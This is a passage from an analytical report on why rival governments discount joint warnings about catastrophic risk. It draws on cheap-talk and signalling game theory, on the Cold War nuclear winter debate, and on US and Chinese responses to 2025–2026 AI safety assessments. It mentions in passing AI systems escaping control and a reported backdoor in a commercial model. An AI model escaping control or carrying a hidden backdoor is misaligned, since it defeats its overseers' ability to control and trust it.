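Aumann described that motive in 1990, using the assurance game. Two players each choose between a risky action and a safe one. They get 9 each if both take the risk and 7 each if both play safe. If they choose differently, the one who played safe gets 8 and the other gets nothing. Before they choose, one of them promises to take the risk. A player who intended to play safe would make the same promise, because he gets 8 instead of 7 if the other player believes him and takes the risk. Aumann concluded that the promise conveys no information. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, note that the same problem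 arises in an arms race, where each side wants the other to stop building weapons, whatever it plans to do itself.

In the worked example for AI, some states plan to race because they think the danger is small, some would race only out of distrust, and some plan to pause. All three kinds do better if their rival pauses. An alarming report makes the rival more likely to pause, so all three have a reason to endorse it, whether or not they believe it.

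In the earlier example, two states that both put the danger at 15 percent were each 60 percent confident that the other would pause, but needed to be 63 percent confident to pause themselves. If governments would endorse the report whether they meant to pause or race, the rival's endorsement leaves that confidence at 60 percent, and both race. But if about one in eight of the governments that meant to race would refuse to sign, a signature would raise confidence to 63 percent. So even a mostly uninformative endorsement could be enough for both states to pause.

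People also seem to be more trusting than the theory implies they should be. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested Aumann's argument in the laboratory. Players who sent a message before choosing an action usually did what they had said, and their partners tended to believe them. Messages had much less effect when the sender had already chosen. A government that endorses a warning while running its own programme at full speed looks more like a sender who has already chosen.

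Rivals over AI share some interests, since neither wants a catastrophe. How much this helps them believe each other depends on how far their other interests diverge. If the speaker and the listener want exactly the same thing, the speaker can reveal everything and be believed, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, talk is useless (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture). Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between and found that a speaker who knows the truth can credibly report only which of several ranges it lies in. The report is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

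Suppose the danger is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. A government wants its level of caution to match the danger, and a better-informed rival wants the government to be 10 points more cautious. An exact report can't be credible, because a rival who expected to be believed would add 10 points. But the rival can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. The government then sets its caution at the middle of the reported range, which is 65 if the danger is above 30 and 15 if it is below. When the danger is exactly 30, the rival wants caution of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers 65 when the danger is higher and 15 when it is lower, so it gains nothing by lying about which side of 30 the danger is on.

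If the rival wanted only 5 extra points of caution, it could distinguish three ranges, divided at about 13 and 47. If it wanted 25 extra points, nothing it said would be informative. The most alarming range is always the widest, so a source known to want more caution is vaguest when the danger is greatest. This is a problem for a government trying to find out whether the risk is above a particular threshold.

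### One report, two games

A government can have the same suspicion about a panel of scientists that it thinks its rival has influenced. The following example uses illustrative numbers and this report's own arithmetic.

Suppose two states each think there is a 20 percent chance that racing is very dangerous, meaning that it carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. If racing isn't very dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent. Each state therefore puts the overall risk at 6.6 percent. A panel then reports on the danger. An honest panel issues a warning 80 percent of the time if racing is very dangerous and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. A captured panel always issues a warning.

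The panel sounds the alarm. One state fully trusts the panel, and thinks an honest panel is four times as likely to sound the alarm if racing is very dangerous as it is if racing isn't. It raises its probability that racing is very dangerous from 20 to 50 percent, and its estimate of the risk rises to 13.5 percent. The other state thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its rival has captured the panel. It calculates that an alarm was 96 percent likely if racing is very dangerous and 84 percent likely if it isn't, so it treats the alarm as weak evidence. It raises its probability that racing is very dangerous from 20 to 22 percent, and its estimate of the risk rises only to 7.1 percent.

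| Estimated risk of catastrophe | State that trusts the panel | State that thinks capture 80% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| After one alarm | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| After two alarms | 20.4% | 7.1% |
| After one report without an alarm | 3.4% | 3.4% |

Both states began with the same view of the danger, below the 10 percent threshold, and read the same report. Afterwards, one has the preferences of an assurance game, while the other still has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Both will therefore race, like the states at 5 and 15 percent in the earlier example.

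With these numbers, even a state that puts the chance of capture at only 25 percent ends up slightly below the threshold. If an honest panel were right 95 percent of the time instead of 80, a state could put the chance of capture as high as about 42 percent and still cross the threshold. But the added accuracy would do very little to persuade a state that thought capture 80 percent likely, since its estimate would reach only 7.4 percent.

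Repeating the alarm doesn't help either. A second independent finding by the same panel raises the trusting state's estimate of the risk to 20.4 percent but leaves the suspicious state's estimate unchanged, because a captured panel would have sounded the alarm both times. Each alarm also makes the suspicious state more confident that the panel is captured, with the first raising that belief from 80 to 93 percent. A report that raised no alarm would remove the suspicion entirely, because a captured panel would never write one, so both states would believe it.

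A panel can be captured without bribery or threats. If its organisers invited only worried scientists, it would sound the alarm whatever the evidence. The disagreement can persist even when one side has good reason to trust the panel. If Beijing had left its scientists alone, it would know this and could take their findings at face value. Washington would have only Beijing's assurance, which Beijing could also give if it had interfered. Real assessments, including those of nuclear winter, have met this kind of suspicion.

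### When talk alone can help

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk between rivals can sometimes help a great deal, even though everyone has a motive to sound peaceful. In their model, two governments each decide whether to build new weapons, and each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Nearly all governments would prefer that neither side build, but a few have such low costs that they would build whatever the other side did.

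Suppose the cost of building weapons is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. A government that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses 10, and one that arms against an unarmed rival gains 0.1. The 1.25 percent of governments with costs below 0.1 always build. The chance of facing one of them leads governments with costs up to 0.22 to build as a precaution, which raises the share that build to 2.8 percent. The larger share leads governments with slightly higher costs to build too, and after fourteen such steps every government builds.

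This resembles the spiral among states with slightly different estimates of the danger, but the cause here is uncertainty about what the other government wants. More research on AI wouldn't reveal the private cost, which could reflect a leader's desire for prestige or the demands of a domestic constituency.

Now let each government announce, before it decides, that it is a dove or a hawk. One might expect them all to say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which they don't:

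- Normal governments, with high costs, say "dove" and mean it.
- Very tough governments, including those that would build regardless, also say "dove", because this gives them the best chance of facing an unarmed rival.
- Fairly tough governments, with costs in between, say "hawk". They care most about doing the same as the other side, and this message settles what the other side will do.

If both governments say "hawk", neither builds, because each has revealed that it isn't one of those that would build regardless. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the normal governments hold back and the very tough ones build. The announcements help because the fairly tough governments say "hawk", so a normal government that hears "dove" has little to fear unless the other government is very tough. If very tough governments are rare enough, the spiral never starts,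 and the probability of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

For AI, endorsing a joint warning would be the dovish message and rejecting it would be the hawkish one. An endorsement would be some evidence that a government did not intend to race, because some governments would refuse to endorse, but a government that did intend to race could still endorse the warning.

The result holds only if governments that would race regardless are very rare and the gain from racing alone is small. It fails in a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström say it is irrelevant to decisions about starting a war if the advantage of moving first is large. These conditions are hard to meet for AI. In the earlier example, each state thought there was a 40 percent chance that its rival would race regardless, and many people in both capitals believe that coming first would bring a very large advantage.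 Even when the conditions hold, there is always another equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples are mixed. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's, with no intention of keeping to the agreement. Britain found it hard to judge how strong his forces were, but decided that trusting him was worth the risk. Both sides may have been sincere when they signed the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. When Churchill proposed a pause in building warships for 1913, Germany responded hawkishly and the arms race continued.

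Hostile statements are easier to believe than friendly ones. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crises in which a threatened state can respond by changing its alliances, building arms or striking first, and finds that an adversary's words alone can affect how others perceive its intentions. This is plausibly because a hostile statement may provoke one of these responses, which gives a government some reason not to make it lightly. Endorsing a report on AI safety provokes no such response, so the endorsement gains no credibility in this way.

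### Reassurance at a price

When words aren't enough to convince a rival, a state can do something that a government with bad intentions would be reluctant to do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), using Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War as his main case. He found that reassurance works if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

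*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives a simple version of his model. Two states meet twice, first over a smaller issue and then over the main one. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other, while for a hostile state these payoffs are reversed. Either state gets −1 if it is exploited and 0 if neither cooperates. The first meeting must be important enough that a hostile state would rather exploit its rival at once than cooperate and wait, but not so important that a benign state won't risk being exploited. Then only benign states cooperate at the first meeting, so each side learns whether the other is benign.

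With these payoffs, if each state gives the other a 20 percent chance of being benign, the first meeting must be worth between 40 and 67 percent as much as the second. If the chance is 10 percent, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 percent. Kydd is right that a suitable first step exists however little the states trust each other. But the less they trust each other, the more precisely they have to choose it, which is hard because neither knows exactly how the other values what is at stake.

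Yoder and Haynes tested the model with laboratory subjects. Cooperation at the first meeting built trust, and it worked best when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But the effects were much smaller than in the theory. Benign pairs often failed to cooperate even in the best conditions, and low initial trust made reassurance significantly harder.

For AI, signing a statement is too small a step, since a government that meant to race would lose little by signing. Halting all advanced development is too large a step for a government that doubts its rival. An intermediate step, such as delaying one important system or opening one laboratory to foreign inspectors, might show whether a government means to race. The rival would have to be able to see the step. There would also have to be enough time for a second one, so this kind of reassurance is less useful if leaders expect a single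 breakthrough to decide the race.

### Whose warning to believe

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that a state may believe a mediator who favors it more readily than an impartial one, although advocates of joint assessments usually assume that an impartial panel will be the most credible. The argument applies when a mediator tells one side to make a concession because the other side will otherwise fight. A mediator who cares only about peace has a reason to say this whether or not it is true, because a frightened party concedes more and war becomes less likely. The party knows this, so it ignores the warning. It will believe a mediator who wants it to do well, since that mediator would have told it to stand firm if that were safe.

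He illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent word to Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British and General Galtieri didn't believe it. In 1999 a Russian envoy, whose government was friendly to Serbia, warned Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Two cases can't establish the theory, and other scholars doubt that Milošević accepted because of the threat of invasion.

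Experts who want above all to prevent an AI catastrophe are much like the mediator who cares only about peace. They have a reason to sound the alarm even when the evidence is doubtful, because alarm makes restraint more likely. A president might reasonably give more weight to a general who badly wants to win the race but still says it is too dangerous. However, an adviser who wanted to win even more than the president did would have a reason to hide the danger. For the warning to be informative, the adviser also needs to know something the president doesn't.

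Bias has the opposite effect when the messenger's job is to vouch for the rival. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) considers a mediator that tells each side whether the other would return cooperation, as in an assurance game, or exploit it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A biased mediator will vouch falsely for its favourite, and one that cares only about cooperation will vouch for both sides whatever their preferences. In a single encounter, the mediator can be credible to both sides only if it would rather see neither cooperate than see either one exploited. If it expects to be consulted again, and would lose that role after vouching for a state that cheats, a modest bias does less harm to its credibility.

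Scientists who fear catastrophe may not meet that condition. If they think two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, they would rather see one state pause, even if its rival takes advantage, than see both race. They would therefore be tempted to tell each government that the other can be trusted.

A scientific panel may also have nothing to add about a rival's intentions. According to Fey and Ramsay, a mediator with no independent source of information achieves nothing that the parties couldn't achieve by talking directly, whatever its bias. A panel has its own evidence about AI, but it has very little about what leaders in Washington or Beijing intend, apart from what they choose to tell it.

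A warning is most persuasive when it goes against the known interests of whoever gives it. Suppose the panel in the earlier example were dominated by people who profit from rapid development, and it warned only 20 percent of the time when racing is very dangerous and 2 percent of the time when it isn't. Its warning would raise a state's estimate of the risk from 6.6 to 18.4 percent, compared with 13.5 percent for a warning from the honest panel. But this panel would stay silent four times out of five when the danger is real.

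A warning gains credibility from going against the speaker's interests only if the audience knows what those interests are. A company that says its own product is dangerous may be advertising the product's power, or hoping for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. This condition is even harder for states to meet. When a government says that racing is dangerous, it is always partly telling its rival to slow down, so the statement is never clearly against its interest. Admitting that its own systems had escaped control would clearly be against its interest, because the admission would embarrass the government and give others grounds to demand restrictions on it. A rival might still suspect a trick unless the admission came with evidence that it could check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* makes a similar distinction between cheap talk, in which a speaker can say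 anything, and verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie.

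## Assessments dismissed as strategic: nuclear winter and AI

A government may dismiss an international assessment because it thinks the finding is wrong, because it distrusts the scientists or the rival state that cites them, or because it objects to the institution. It may think, for instance, that the United Nations should stay out of the subject. A state that doubts the finding or distrusts those presenting it will be less worried than the scientists hoped. But if it objects only to the institution, it may be as worried as they are, so its refusal to sign is poor evidence of what it believes about the danger.

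### A catastrophe that would follow even a successful attack

Research on nuclear winter is the closest historical parallel to an assessment of AI catastrophe that would harm all sides, because nuclear winter would have harmed even the winner of a war and scientists from both rival states studied it.

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from burning cities and forests could block sunlight after a nuclear war. Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues were already calculating how dust from the explosions would affect the climate, using what they had learned from dust storms on Mars. They added smoke to their calculations and published the results in *Science* in December 1983. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment written with two other American intelligence services, summarises their main scenario. About 10,400 weapons explode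 with a combined force of 5 billion tons of TNT and put 225 million tons of smoke into the air. For more than a week, less than 5 percent of sunlight reaches the ground across much of the northern hemisphere. Temperatures on land stay below freezing for about three months. In another scenario, a war one-fiftieth the size but aimed entirely at cities also has large effects on the climate, although that calculation used different assumptions about smoke.

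Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that, if the study was right, a country could destroy its enemy's whole arsenal in a surprise attack and still freeze and starve, even if nobody fired back. He suggested that the danger might begin between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and he wanted the world's total to fall below 1,000. Each superpower had more than 20,000 at the time. *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, remarked that disarmament groups had "predictably" taken up the idea. Some Americans therefore distrusted the people presenting the idea even before they considered Moscow.

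Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, reached similar results in August 1983. They found that a war with about 6,300 warheads could cut sunlight in the northern hemisphere by 90 percent or more and cool the continents by up to 30 degrees Celsius. According to the National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), they described their results as in "qualitative accord" with those of Turco and colleagues, but stressed that they could not verify many of their assumptions. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, wanted to refute the theory and criticised it in print, but he conceded that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter. People who made their living from nuclear weapons had little reason to invent this danger, so a sceptical president might have believed their study. But the laboratory wrote it for internal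 use, and it played little part in the public argument.

### The Soviet confirmation

The first Soviet study appeared in the same month. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, gave the work to the academy's Computer Centre, where Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov built a model of the whole atmosphere. Turco and colleagues had used a one-dimensional model, which tracks only how conditions change with height. The Soviet model was the first used on this problem to cover latitude and longitude as well. A run took 40 hours on a Soviet computer and would have taken about eight minutes on the best American one. The Soviet team still presented a finished report, printed in English, at a seminar in Sicily about four months after Soviet scientists had probably first seen the American data.

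The Soviet team found that temperatures over the United States would fall by about 40 degrees, while Western models that allowed for the warmth of the oceans were finding falls of around 10. The difference came mostly from the Soviet inputs. The team assumed the equivalent of about 700 million tons of smoke, where Turco and colleagues had estimated 100 to 300 million. They also assumed that the smoke and dust absorbed all the sunlight, when 50 to 70 percent would have been more reasonable. The American analysts reported that Soviet scientists admitted the errors in private but kept repeating the results in public. Aleksandrov told a Soviet news agency that a nuclear war "of any dimensions" would end the human race or reduce it to a level below the prehistoric.

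Journalists around the world reported the Soviet work as independent confirmation, but it relied on American data and on a model that Aleksandrov had adapted from an American one he obtained on research visits to the United States. Even scrupulous work with that model and data could have added only a little to what the Americans already knew.

The Soviet side also acted as though it was promoting a conclusion. It did not take up proposals to run the Soviet and American models on the same inputs. American scientists asked for data from Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which might have reduced the uncertainty about dust, but received none. Higher officials apparently vetoed joint experiments. Foreign guests sometimes arrived at a conference to find that their Soviet hosts had already drafted its final report. The analysts concluded that Moscow's main purpose was to use Western scientists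 to persuade Western voters that the American arsenal was too large. The Soviet press did not discuss why the government was resisting deep cuts in its own missiles despite its professed fear of nuclear winter.

The Soviet side had some points in its favor. The analysts admitted in a footnote that a few Western scientists considered the Soviet research original and useful, and they noted that Soviet scientists were not the only ones to exaggerate. Few governments would readily give a rival data from weapons tests. Some of Aleksandrov's sharpest critics were other Soviet scientists, including the climatologist Mikhail Budyko, so people could doubt the official line without siding with the Americans.

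### Doubts that owed nothing to Moscow

Most of the scientific objections would have been just as strong if no Soviet scientist had ever mentioned nuclear winter. The biggest was that nobody knew how much of a city would burn, how sooty the smoke would be, how high it would rise or how quickly rain would wash it out. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), a report that Congress required from the American defence secretary, cites a study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities. The study found that wildfires there would produce between 30 and almost 300 times less smoke than Turco and colleagues had assumed, depending on the month.

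The American National Academy of Sciences had looked at the same uncertainties in December 1984 and still found a "clear possibility" that a major war would severely affect much of the northern temperate zone. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the worldwide federation of scientific unions, followed in 1985 with a larger international review, which took three years and involved 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. Soviet scientists, including Aleksandrov, attended its meetings. In *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Malone quoted the review's main conclusion that the effects of smoke on climate could matter more globally than the blast, heat and local fallout, and that countries outside the war were also at great risk. He claimed that this had resolved the scientific issue.

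Scientists still disagreed about how cold a nuclear winter would be. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that their three-dimensional model gave much milder and shorter cooling than the 1983 study, and people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn". A paper in *Nature* that November, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), reported that published estimates for smoke varied so widely that they could be used to predict either minor or massive effects on climate. The same month, in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the theory was dead. He began with Sagan's own statement (1983) that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than others.

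Seitz overstated his case, because the danger did not depend on the coldest estimates being right. The intelligence analysts had noted in 1984 that even if the early research was wrong by a factor of ten, the cooling might still significantly damage crops in some areas. A government could reasonably have lowered its estimate of the danger after 1986, but not to zero.

SCOPE's review came about as close as anything in the Cold War to the joint assessment that people now propose for AI. It included scientists from both rivals, reached an alarming conclusion, and survived later criticism reasonably well. The United Nations then commissioned its own study from experts chosen with geographical balance in mind. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly (1989) voted 145 to none, with nine abstentions, to commend that study and its conclusions to all member states.

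### Why the arsenals stayed

Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wrote that, given what scientists knew, a nuclear war might cause months of freezing temperatures or have no lasting effect on the climate. The Defense Department had been funding research on nuclear winter since 1983 and planned to raise the annual budget from $400,000 to $2.5 million by 1986.

He wrote of the Soviet contribution that on this subject "it is hard to tell the difference between scientific workers and propagandists". The department later paid for another report on how the Soviets were exploiting the theory. American officials discounted what Soviet scientists said but continued to take American scientists seriously. According to the National Security Archive (2022), by 1988 an interagency study was projecting "severe disruption" of food production after a nuclear war, and President Reagan had called nuclear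 winter "theoretically possible".

Weinberger said American policy would have stayed the same even without the scientific doubts and the distrust, so neither explains why it did. He recalled that officials had studied other possible global effects of nuclear war, and had concluded each time that the basic policy would be sound even if the effect were very severe. The policy was to prevent nuclear war by maintaining a strong American arsenal. On this view, a worse catastrophe was a stronger reason for deterrence. He also argued that Reagan's planned missile defences might protect the climate better than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

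Nuclear winter would have come from using the weapons, so a government could believe in it completely and still keep them, as long as it expected never to fire them. If the United States had cut its arsenal alone, the Soviet arsenal would still have been large enough to cause a nuclear winter, so Weinberger insisted that major cuts be mutual and verifiable. A government that believed in AI catastrophe would find it harder to reason this way, because building the most advanced systems could itself be dangerous.

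Each government also failed to learn what the other believed. Some people argued that fear of a nuclear winter would now deter the Soviet Union, so the United States could relax. Weinberger replied that he could not be confident the Soviets expected such effects, and that Americans would probably never be certain. If Soviet leaders thought the issue should change their strategy, he wrote, "those views have so far been hidden from us".

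Velikhov said he had personally briefed the Soviet foreign minister, the defence minister and the former head of the general staff. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had essentially the same scientific basis for understanding the problem as American leaders, and probably expected cold and darkness in some regions but not the end of life on Earth. The analysts still expected no change in Soviet weapons policy, partly because the evidence was not yet convincing, but more importantly because Soviet leaders "do not see any apparent response in US strategic programs". Each government's unchanged programme thus gave the other a reason to continue its own. This is an American interpretation, and the analysts admitted they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought. But it resembles the failure of the fourth premise, where two governments hold similar beliefs but neither can see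 that the other does.

Weinberger wrote that the understanding of nuclear winter "should be commonly held by all of the nuclear powers", and he blamed Soviet behaviour for preventing this. The analysts suggested watching Soviet food stockpiles to find out what Soviet leaders really believed. Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of survival on stored supplies. If it began to stockpile food for a year, that would be an early sign that leaders were taking the theory seriously, because a government that is only pretending to be afraid has little reason to buy that much food.

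Historians disagree about whether the theory eventually had an effect. Knoblauch (2014) reports that Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the subject, thought it did little to shape policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that it influenced the American debate and resonated in the Soviet Union. There, the dissident Vladimir Brodsky used it in demonstrations against his own government, which tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". As Knoblauch summarises the argument, Congress largely ignored nuclear winter but Mikhail Gorbachev listened, and it may have given him one more reason to cut military spending. The failing Soviet economy was another reason, so it is hard to say how much nuclear winter mattered.

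Later events suggest that suspicion of Moscow was never the main obstacle. After the Cold War, scientists turned to the effects of a war between India and Pakistan, a subject that could not serve Soviet propaganda. Government interest has still remained low, as far as public information shows, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024). Diaz-Maurin (2024) reported in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* that when the UN voted on the study in late 2024, China was the only nuclear power in favour. The United States abstained, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. Moscow had once promoted this science eagerly, so its vote supports the view that it had mainly wanted to influence Western opinion. But the votes of Britain and France show that a nuclear power may oppose such a study even when it does not suspect a rival of being behind it.

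### Washington turns down two AI assessments

The United States backed the first *International AI Safety Report* in 2025. It did not back the second, in February 2026, although about 30 countries and international organisations did, including China, Britain and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. He did not say why, and the Commerce Department, which the 2025 report had named as a participant, did not reply when a journalist asked.

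The administration may have refused because it was withdrawing from international commitments generally, rather than because it disbelieved the findings. In January it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, so it might have declined to sign whatever the report said. Suppose, for illustration, that an American government unworried by AI would certainly have refused, and a worried one would have had a 90 percent chance of refusing. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then raise the probability of an unworried government only from 50 to about 53 percent.

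The US government had reasonable grounds for not endorsing the report. American companies build many of the systems it assesses, and foreign regulators could quote an endorsed text against them. Officials could correct mistakes by commenting on the drafts without creating that risk. They could also have publicly identified any finding they thought was false, but they did not.

When the General Assembly met to appoint the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, asked for a recorded vote and gave Washington's reasons for opposing the panel. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (United Nations, 2026) reports that she registered a "strong objection to the establishment" of the panel "as currently constituted" and spoke "with sovereignty in mind". She called the panel and the related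 Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should return to its core missions rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Desmarais, 2026) quotes a further remark, that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

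These objections all concern the institution. The panel had not yet written anything, and Lovelace is not reported to have criticised any of its experts. Taken literally, the charge that the UN was trying to regulate AI is wrong about the panel, which can only assess research, but it makes more sense as a prediction that regulation would follow. Reports on climate change fed into negotiations over emissions, and the Assembly had set up a dialogue between governments alongside this panel. A country that leads in a technology can expect to lose influence if a body where every state has one vote begins to shape the rules for that technology. That is a strategic reason to object, but it would apply equally if AI were completely safe or extremely dangerous.

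The 117 votes in favour do not show that 117 states were alarmed about AI catastrophe, because a state could support the panel for other reasons. China's representative urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less AI expertise, as a "core issue". Uruguay's representative, speaking for China and a large group of developing countries, emphasised those countries' fair inclusion in AI governance.

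American officials have shown concern about AI through other channels. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that AI could be used to attack American banks on a large scale and told the financial sector to prepare. The American directives on AI security followed a few weeks later. The administration thus became more worried about misuse while refusing to take part in either international assessment. This is much weaker evidence about its views on loss of control, which it has discussed less.

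Ukraine's objection was different. It supported the panel and joined a statement in which the European Union and other countries called on the members to protect their independence. But its representative expressed "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. Desmarais lists Andrei Neznamov as the Russian member. The representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and that these links raised concerns about a conflict of interest. This is distrust of a messenger, which is understandable from a country that Russia has invaded.

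The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one and approve the rest, and its abstention is not evidence against the other 39. A single member would also struggle to distort a report that needs broad agreement among 40, though he might get a sentence softened or dropped. Britain's representative urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion. A suspicious government could then look for signs of interference, though it would be less likely to detect the influence of a rival's nominee who simply argued persuasively in a closed meeting.

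### Chinese suspicions

China has endorsed both AI assessments, so its suspicions are mostly about the United States. They date back to at least 2023, when China's ambassador warned the Security Council against letting AI become a runaway horse and, in the same speech, accused an unnamed developed country of obstructing other countries' technology in pursuit of hegemony.

Xiao describes the state of the quarrel in September 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". American officials were also considering extra security reviews of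 Chinese models. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and Alibaba told its staff to stop using it. Because each country was treating the other's AI as a security threat, a Chinese official who heard an American say that AI was dangerous could reasonably wonder whether the warning applied to all AI or only to Chinese AI.

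American leaders have supplied much of the evidence for this suspicion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 about the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". The next month Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead.

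The Chinese case can be put more strongly than the word "hegemonism" suggests. The United States has far more computing power for AI than China, and it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. A halt by both countries today would preserve that gap, and talk of danger that slowed only China would widen it. A leader in Beijing could believe every technical finding about AI and still ask why the country in the lead should be the one to propose a halt, particularly when the American president says that the winner takes everything. An American warning would be easier to take at face value if it came with an offer to slow down first or to share the benefits.

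These suspicions are mainly about who presents the findings. Xiao seems to accept the findings themselves, and proposes that the two governments organise their talks around the three categories of risk in the *International AI Safety Report*. Xiao thinks the main obstacles to cooperation are political, not technical, and that the United States makes them worse when it announces sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But Xiao is a scholar writing for foreign readers. Officials responsible for China's economic growth may also doubt the findings themselves, and they have less reason to say so in English.

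Distrust also affects who can deliver a finding. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that they need to be able to meet without fear of making future travel or academic exchanges harder. If taking part in a joint assessment can damage a career, the scientists who still take part will tend to be the ones their own governments trust most, and the other side has reason to be especially wary of them.

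### American suspicions

Washington mainly suspects that China talks about AI safety to get chips. People usually cite as evidence the two governments' first official dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Singer writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese side brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two delegations made no meaningful progress.

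In a "chips for safety" trade, the United States would relax its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer says Washington rejected this trade in 2024 and should reject it again. The United States has good reasons to do so. Safety measures that protect China from its own AI systems are worth adopting even if it gets nothing in return, so if China asks for chips in exchange, it may not think the danger is very great. More chips would also let China develop advanced AI faster, and Americans would find it hard to check whether China was keeping its promise.

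Still, the request is weaker evidence than it appears. A government would ask for chips if it thought it might get them, whether it was terrified of AI or indifferent to it. Export controls were also China's most important dispute with the United States over AI in 2024, so it had reason to send diplomats to discuss them whether or not it believed that AI could cause a catastrophe. However, Singer writes that recognition of the most extreme risks is "no longer one-sided", which suggests that China took them less seriously than the United States did at the time. If so, Beijing may have doubted the finding as well as wanting chips.

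China has since done more of what one would expect from a government that takes the danger seriously. Singer mentions that it has begun investing more in AI safety, and that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but a shortage of chips, rather than fear, could explain that. The tests are the sign most like the year's supply of grain, because they cost money and are useful mainly to someone who thinks the risk might be real. But they are cheap compared with a frontier AI programme, and a government could pay for them to improve its image abroad.

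Americans who suspect China can also fairly complain that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for talks with Washington, as Xiao concedes. That leaves them to guess what China wants from talks about AI risk, and after Geneva the obvious guess is that it wants chips.

### Warnings from people who sell the product

Much of what governments know about the risks of advanced AI comes from the companies that build it, so anyone who distrusts those companies can also distrust an assessment that relies on them. Singer calls American developers the foremost experts on their own products and wants them to advise the American side in talks with China, but warns officials to keep the companies' own interests in mind. For example, Chinese companies give away models that compete with the ones American companies sell, so American developers would gain customers if their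 government sanctioned Chinese rivals on security grounds. Officials in Beijing could therefore see an American executive's warning as an attempt to win customers with the government's help.

This doubt concerns the speaker's motives, and it is less plausible when someone gives up a job to speak. Desmarais reports that around the time of the UN vote Mrinank Sharma, who had left his job as a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in an open letter that "the world is in peril", although he blamed other crises as well as AI. Xiao reports that the chief executive of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, another Chinese company, have publicly emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment. The suspicion that safety talk protects an American lead does not explain their statements. These company leaders may have commercial reasons for wanting to look responsible, but they are unlikely to want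 to keep China behind.

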